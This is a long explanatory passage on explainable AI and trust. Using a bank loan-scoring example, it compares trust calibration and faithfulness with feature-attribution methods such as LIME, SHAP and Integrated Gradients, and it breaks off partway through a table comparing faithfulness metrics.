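# Explainable AI and the design of trustworthy systems

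## What is an explanation meant to add to a trustworthy system?

Explainable AI is a field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. It exists because many accurate models are opaque. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit past data, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model produced a given output. An explanation method produces an account of the model that a person can follow. The usual argument for building such methods into products is that people need to know when to depend on a system and when to doubt it.

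Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely each new applicant is to repay, and a loan officer sees this score before deciding. Different people want different explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) works through a similar case. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. The loan officer wants to check whether the recommendation for a particular applicant makes sense. An auditor or regulator wants to understand the model as a whole and check whether it complies with the law. A rejected applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what to change before applying again. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) adds that the applicant may also want grounds to contest the decision.

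An explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) gives the example of a bank explaining a refusal by saying that the applicant's profile resembles that of someone else it refused. A developer can use this to check that the model behaves consistently, but the applicant can't act on it. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports that banks ran their AI systems alongside older rule-based ones, and that fixed lending standards accounted for most refusals of consumer loans. In such a bank, explaining the AI model often does not explain why a loan was refused.

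### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. The scoring model is trustworthy if it does what people depend on it to do. Trust is a person's belief or attitude that the system will do it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour. The officer relies on the score when she approves a loan because of it. An observer can record that act, but has to infer her attitude or ask her about it.

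People's trust in a system often does not match their reliance on it. Lee and See borrow from social psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An officer may trust the model but still assess an application by hand because opening the tool takes more time than it saves. Another may distrust the model but follow it because forty applications are waiting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes people who have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and others who trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without properly assessing its advice.

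Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. (Some philosophers use "reliance" differently. As Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, explain, that usage reserves the word for inanimate things, whose failure does not leave us feeling betrayed.)

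Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the worry about misplaced trust in machines to the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to notice a navigation fault. They also mention paper-mill operators who made the opposite mistake of rejecting automatic controllers that would have helped them.

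Their remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust, above the line, leads people to misuse the system, and distrust, below it, leads them to neglect it.

Lee and See refine this in two ways. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An officer has poor resolution if she trusts a model that ranks borrowers well about as much as one that barely beats guessing. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An officer with high specificity might trust the scores of salaried applicants and doubt those of people with irregular incomes. She might also doubt every score for a while after interest rates rise sharply, if the bank trained the model on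 data from years when credit was cheap.

Lee and See divide the information that supports calibrated trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record provides information about performance, while an explanation mostly provides information about process, from which the user is supposed to infer how far to trust the result. Lee and See warn that making such information available will not ensure appropriate trust, because people also have to be able to take it in.

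### Trust in a contract

This account of calibration doesn't specify what the officer trusts the model to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in an AI system is always trust in a contract, meaning a stated or tacit commitment about how the system will behave. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it will and accept vulnerability to what it does. This requires the person to perceive a risk. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it.

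The bank's model is subject to several contracts at once. The officer relies on it to separate people who will repay from people who will default, and she risks making a bad loan. The applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve, or being charged a higher interest rate for it. The auditor checks a contract of non-discrimination but has no stake in any single score. On this account, an inspector can establish that a model is trustworthy without trusting it. A model can also satisfy one contract and break another, since scores that predict default well may still discriminate. Asking whether people trust the model is therefore an incomplete question, and an explanation that supports confidence in its accuracy may provide no information about its fairness.

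Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether trust would fall if the model got worse and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the officer trusts the bank's scoring tool because it has an attractive screen, and the model happens to be good. Her trust is at the right level, so it falls on Lee and See's diagonal, yet it is unwarranted. If a botched update ruined the model but left the screen unchanged, she would go on approving loans. Jacovi and colleagues, whose own example also involves an interface, note that some writers say "calibrated" where they say "warranted", but the distinction still matters because trust can match the model's quality by luck.

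An explanation can reassure people without giving them good reason to trust a system. An officer who sees a tidy list of reasons beside each score may be reassured just because the list is there. That reassurance is unwarranted if a bad model's scores would come with an equally tidy list.

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that distrust can be warranted too, so a good explanation should lower trust in a model that is worse than its user believed. A finding that an explanation raised trust therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how good the model was. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses the "explainability-trust hypothesis", the assumption in many studies that explaining a system increases trust in it, and contrasts this with using explanations to reveal faults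 that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) found that papers on AI ethics often assumed the link between explanation and trust without describing it in detail or offering evidence.

Jacovi and colleagues give a more careful version of the aim, in which an explanation should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a system that deserves it, or increase distrust in one that does not, always with respect to a stated contract. A developer who uses an explanation to find and repair a fault improves the system itself. The loan officer uses the model as it is, so the explanation can only improve her judgement of it.

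### Which system, and which case

Even warranted trust in a system can be too general to help with a particular decision. Suppose the bank has an old model that judges 70 of every 100 applicants correctly and a new one that judges 90 correctly. An officer who trusts the new model more has calibrated her trust across systems. But if she accepts all of its outputs, she overrelies on it in ten cases out of every hundred, and her general trust in the model doesn't help her identify which ten. To calibrate her trust across cases, she would have to accept the 90 correct outputs and reject the 10 incorrect ones.

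Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, treat knowing when to trust the model in each case as the key to AI-assisted decisions, and distinguish this sharply from raising trust. Advertising a model's high overall accuracy may make people accept more of its outputs without helping them tell which are correct. Users need a sense of the model's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) sets the same goal for high-stakes uses, saying that people should recognise when reliability is high or low and adapt, whatever their average level of trust.

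Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but can still be useful if an explanation shows where its errors fall. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 50 are salaried and 50 are self-employed. The model is right about 45 of the salaried applicants but only 5 of the self-employed, so it is right half the time. An officer who knows this pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90 times.

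Much of the appeal of explaining single outputs comes from the hope that explanations will alert people when a model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in such cases, there might be no feature of the application that stands out as a strong contributor, so the explanation would look inconclusive and the officer would take it as a warning.

All of this assumes that a right answer exists and that someone can eventually learn it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) call trust calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decisions and object that it suits only well-defined problems with fixed goals and known options. The officer's task nearly fits this description, although the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An applicant deciding whether to borrow at all, or to wait a year, faces a different problem,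 partly because they must work out what they want and which alternatives they have. Knowing exactly how far to trust the credit score does little to help with that. Benk and Sokol criticize researchers for applying the idea of trust without checking whether its assumptions hold, but they do not conclude that trust is irrelevant.

### The families of explanation

Some explanations cover a single output, which suits the officer and the applicant, while others describe the model's overall behaviour, which suits the auditor. Many are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them for a model that was not designed to be understood directly.

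A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, so the officer might see that income raised a score by 12 points and a missed payment lowered it by 30. Methods calculate these numbers differently. Some remove features and record how the output changes.

A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended the loan if the applicant's debts had been 8,000 instead of 11,000. This kind of explanation helps someone who wants to reverse a refusal, provided they can make the change.

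Explanations by similar examples show past cases that resemble the current one. Arya and colleagues suggest them for a loan officer, who can compare an applicant recommended for approval with similar applicants the bank has approved.

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate procedure to explain it, because its structure, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, is the explanation. The auditor can read the rules and trace any applicant's result by hand.

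A self-explanation is a language model's account of why it gave an answer, such as a paragraph defending its assessment of an applicant's business plan. It differs from a reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before its final answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, but the explanation beside the score lists income and payment history. The officer finds the explanation convincing, though it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who later co-wrote the contractual account, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a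 judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation at face value. At the bank, such an explanation might lead an auditor to clear a model that penalises whole neighbourhoods, or an applicant to spend a year raising an income that hardly affected the score.

An explanation can also be correct but sound absurd. If the score depends on the length of the employer's name, for example, the developer would very much want to know.

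People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation, so asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to favour the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, though the highlights never reflected what the model had used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate quality that needs its own evaluation.

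Jacovi and Goldberg hold inherently interpretable models to the same standard, since calling a model interpretable is a claim that someone has to verify. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, loses information and will mislead for some inputs, so they ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggested that training language models on human feedback could work against faithful self-explanations, and criticized most evaluations for measuring only plausibility.

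### From explanation to action

For an explanation to improve a decision in the way its designers intend, it has to pass four steps:

1. It is faithful to the model.
2. The user understands it.
3. It bears on the user's question.
4. It changes what the user does.

Most of this sequence comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that explaining a model produces warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and compares it with their own idea of sound reasoning, on points that matter to the contract. The last step comes from Lee and See's distinction between an attitude and an act.

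The bank can lose the benefit of an explanation at any point. The explanation that omits the postcode is not faithful to the model. A small decision tree built on accounting ratios may be perfectly faithful, but an officer with no training in accounts cannot tell whether its rules make sense. An applicant who wants to know what to do before applying again may get an accurate and clear statement that age counted most against them. An officer may see that a score rests on an out-of-date record and still follow it, because overriding the model means filling in a form and the queue is long.

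Such losses compound. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). An explanation can sometimes help even if it skips a step, as the imagined punctuation highlights do although they aren't faithful. But it helps only while its appearance happens to correlate with the quality of the output, and a routine update to the model could end that correlation without anyone noticing.

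Explanations that change the officer's decisions also have to make them more accurate. The model is right about 90 applicants in 100. If explanations lead her to overrule 20 of those outputs, ten wrong and ten right, she corrects ten errors and introduces ten new ones, and the bank's decisions are exactly as accurate as before.

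## How accurately do explanation methods describe a model?

The numbers in a feature attribution may not represent what the model's output depends on. This is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of a complex model's reasons, and because "what the output depends on" has several sensible meanings that lead to different numbers.

A toy credit model with two features shows how these meanings come apart. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not. Let b be 1 if they have never missed a payment and 0 if they have. The model is

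score = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

The last term, an interaction, adds 0.2 only when the applicant has both the job and the clean record. An applicant with neither scores 0.2, one with only the job scores 0.5, one with only the clean record 0.3, and one with both 0.8.

Removing the clean record lowers the applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.5, so one reasonable measure of its contribution is 0.3. By the same measure, the job contributes 0.5, because removing only the job lowers the score to 0.3. These contributions add up to 0.8, but the applicant with both features scores only 0.6 more than the applicant with neither, because this method counts the interaction between the features twice.

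### How the main methods produce attributions

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive a model's output is to a tiny change in each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to networks that classify images. For a given image and a class, such as "dog", they calculated the derivative of the dog score with respect to every pixel. They then displayed the sizes of the derivatives, ignoring their signs, as a picture called a saliency map. Small changes to the brightest pixels would affect the score most. The calculation is fast because a single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives.

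In effect, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation that is accurate only near the given image. If a and b in the toy model can take any value between 0 and 1, the derivatives for the applicant with both features are 0.3 + 0.2b = 0.50 for the job and 0.1 + 0.2a = 0.30 for the record. These match the drops in score from removing one feature at a time, because the toy score changes linearly when only one feature varies.

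Most models also have curves and flat stretches, where gradients can mislead. Suppose a score climbs with income up to 60,000 and then stays level. An applicant earning 80,000 gets a gradient of zero for income, although they would score much lower with no income. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic defect. It requires a method to give a feature a non-zero attribution if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different outputs.

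LIME looks at a wider neighbourhood and needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Describe the input as a set of simple parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
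4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to these outputs, using only a small number of parts. Its coefficients are the attributions.

LIME fits a simple model g by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of g and the original model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Different weightings can give different results, each correct for its setting. If all four combinations of job and record in the toy model count equally, the best linear fit gives the job a coefficient of 0.40 and the record 0.20. If the weighting almost ignores the distant applicant with neither feature, the coefficients approach 0.50 and 0.30.

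Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. First, the parts of the input chosen for the explanation may not capture what the model uses. In their example, no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, the model may be so irregular near the input that no linear model fits it. In that case, they suggest measuring how poorly the linear model fits the sampled variants and showing the result to the user.

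Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat stretches by collecting gradients along a route. The developer picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, calculates the gradient at many points along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies each average by the distance that feature has travelled. For feature i, with input x and baseline x′, the attribution is

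(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The applicant on 80,000 now gets a positive attribution for income, because the route from zero passes through the range where the score rises. In the toy model, the baseline is the applicant with neither feature, and a and b both equal α along the route. The gradient for the job is 0.3 + 0.2α, which averages 0.40, and the gradient for the record is 0.1 + 0.2α, which averages 0.20. The attributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores, 0.60, a property called completeness.

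SHAP reaches the same total by a different route. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. The toy model has only two orders:

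| Order | Job adds | Clean record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Clean record first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

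Losing the clean record would lower the model's output for the applicant by 0.30, although SHAP attributes only 0.20 to it. The attribution is still correct, because SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, whereas losing the record removes all of it. An officer who reads the attribution may wrongly assume that losing the record would lower the output by 0.20.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style regression recovers these values if it uses one particular weighting of the variants, a version they call Kernel SHAP. They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes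 at least as much as before in every combination.

This proof depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so SHAP averages over values the feature might have had. Suppose a model uses only income, scoring high earners 1 and low earners 0. Half of applicants are high earners, who all live in the north of the city, and the rest are low earners, who all live in the south. A high earner scores 0.5 above the average. If SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, income gets the full 0.5 and postcode gets 0. If it fills them in with values that fit the known ones, income and postcode get 0.25 each, because the postcode alone is enough to predict the score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but offer the first as a simplifying approximation. An auditor checking whether a model uses postcodes could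 therefore reach opposite conclusions from two calculations that are both called SHAP.

Sundararajan and colleagues made a uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and prove four corrected versions. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are each the only method to satisfy their own list of properties, so these proofs give no basis for choosing between them. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues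 call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

### Tests with randomized models

Mathematical properties do not show whether a saliency map from a real network reflects what that network learned. One early check was whether the map's bright region covered the object in the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a network can also use the surroundings as evidence, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Another check was to alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's score fell. They object that the score might fall just because the network had never seen such an unnatural image.

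In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that do not require knowing the correct map. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, working from the output layer back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. If the maps stay the same, the method cannot be describing what the network learned. In the label test, they shuffled the training images' labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

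Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using any model.

After several layers of the model had been randomized, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird photograph still showed a recognizable bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which reproduces some of the photograph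 in the map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that these results depend on the task. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so a random network's map and a correct map for a trained network may both highlight it. If they do, their similarity can't be used to judge the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. One used pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed the sanity check as clearly as plain gradients did. The trained network's maps concentrated on the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both pictures.

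Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they argue that the tests are too weak to show which method is better. The two sets of results are compatible, since a method can respond to the model on some tasks and mostly reproduce the image on others. A developer who doesn't know which kind of task they have can't tell which of these the method is doing.

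More recently, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared networks that had learned different things about a translucent watermark. They trained the networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. For one group of networks, they put the watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. For a second group they put it on half of each, and for a third they left it out. The first group did learn to use the clue. Their score on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs.

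All five methods Clark and colleagues tried, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in every group, although it should have stood out mainly in the first if attributions followed what a network had learned. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. Signed attributions might have separated the groups better, because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discard the signs that had responded most clearly to randomization in 2018. But many displays use heatmaps that show only the size of each attribution, and a bright watermark on such a map is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

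### When methods disagree

People who use explanation methods often run several on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always did this, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because they thought these weren't comparable across methods. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

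Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement between two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. If one method lists income, debt and age while another lists income, age and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. The other two measures compare how the two explanations order a chosen set of features, using either a rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

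"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied six explanation methods to models trained on tables, text and images. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On data about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. For news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

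On images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked on patches, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

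Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods compute different quantities. Every method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what total to preserve when passing credit backwards through a network. According to *GRANITE* (2026), when two methods describe the same kind of influence at the same scope, any remaining disagreement comes from how they mask features and treat interactions. In the toy model, for example, 0.30 and 0.20 are both exact figures for the clean record and differ only in how much of the interaction they include.

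The choice of baseline can hide an important feature. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, warns that a region whose values match a constant baseline can get a low attribution even if it is important. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero.

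The reply accounts for much of what Krishna and colleagues measured. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled or with far more samples than usual, so random noise is unlikely to explain the differences. But the data scientists still have to know which quantity they need, and a bar chart labelled "importance" does not show which one it plots.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many people read attributions to learn what would happen if an input changed. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, and an auditor whether the score responds to a feature it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing at such questions.

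The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a baseline, which may be a single input or a whole population. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

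Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and incomes of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 are equally common and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the applicant's score minus the average, so for an applicant on 40,000, income gets an attribution of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Yet a raise to 60,000 would lift their score by 0.3. The attribution would also be 0 if the model gave everyone 0.5, or if it scored the three incomes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise their score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

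An applicant's attribution can also change when the model's scores for incomes near theirs stay the same. If the bank's model gave people earning 20,000 a score of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average score would fall to 0.45 and the attribution for the applicant earning 40,000 would rise to 0.05.

Bilodeau and colleagues make this general by treating the user as someone who tests a hypothesis. The user picks two possible behaviours of the model within some distance of the current input, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. They then apply any rule they like to the attribution in order to decide between the two, and the rule may involve chance. Its specificity is its lowest probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, across all models that behave in that way. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of correctly choosing the alternative, across all models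 that behave in the other way. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores 1 and 0. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule guarantees more than these ways of guessing do.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

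The proof extends the example of the three incomes. Keep the model's behaviour near 40,000 as it is, and change its scores for distant incomes until the average, and with it the attribution, takes any desired value. Linearity carries this over to models with many features. It follows that a model whose score rises with income and a model whose score falls with it can have identical attributions, and any rule that sees only the attribution must treat them alike. (Completeness and linearity do not conflict with each other, although some later papers summarise the theorem that way.)

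This is a worst-case guarantee, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction in which the model's output changed, and whether it identified the features that mattered most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

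SHAP measures a feature's share of the difference between a model's output and its average output. It doesn't predict how the output would change if the feature changed, so the experiment arguably tests it on a question it was never meant to answer. But people do use it to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival.

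There are still several ways to answer the applicant's question despite the theorem. If the model is linear and the user knows it, attributions are enough. Lundberg and Lee show that, when features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. In the three-income example, an applicant on 60,000 gets 0.3 for being 20,000 above the average, so each extra thousand adds 0.015 to the score. For the applicant on 40,000, the distance is zero, so the weight can't be calculated this way, even though the three scores lie on a straight line. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while methods that are complete and linear can still fail.

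For larger changes, the user can run the model on the altered input. An applicant who wants to know how they would score on 45,000 needs one query. Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more queries. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an auditor wants to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random query has a 40% chance of exposing such an effect in the worst case, so five queries catch it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, they calculate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

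### Rankings that change with retraining

An attribution that is accurate today may look quite different after a bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of features by overall importance when some features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Each feature provides much of the same information as the other, and chance events in training may determine which one a model relies on.

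A ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable or complete. It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP. There is a proof that no ranking has all three properties if retraining can reverse the order of two collinear features.

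To prove this, suppose a complete ranking puts income above the debt ratio. To be stable, the ranking must keep that order for every retrained model. But some retrained model gives the debt ratio the larger attribution, so a ranking faithful to that model must put the debt ratio above income. Assuming the opposite order leads to the same contradiction.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that retraining can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues prove that it does when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Income and the debt ratio are correlated but not interchangeable, so experiments are needed to find out how often they would swap. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%.

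Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that make the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common.

Attributions that differ between retrained models may still be correct, because two models can reach the same score by using different features, and faithful explanations should then differ too. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions from at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order of two features remains unsettled. The averaged ranking is more reproducible, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An applicant refused by one particular model needs an explanation of that model, and the average may describe it less accurately than that model's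 own, less stable ranking.

### Measuring faithfulness

If explanation methods compute different quantities, we could score their explanations against the model's behaviour and keep the best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three established criteria for this scoring. Here, s(x) denotes the model's score on the input x.

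Infidelity measures how well attributions predict the effect of changing the input. The evaluator changes the input in various ways and, for each change, adds up the attributions of the changed parts to predict how much the model's score will drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower values are better.

Sufficiency tests whether the features an explanation singles out are enough to support the output. It equals the model's score on the full input, s(x), minus its score when only those features remain, so lower is better.

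Comprehensiveness tests whether the output needs those features. It equals s(x) minus the score after removing them, so higher is better.

All three sound like measures of the same thing, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They compare three explanations, with infidelity measured by removing one feature at a time, and with the two highest attributions as the features singled out:

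| Explanation | Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
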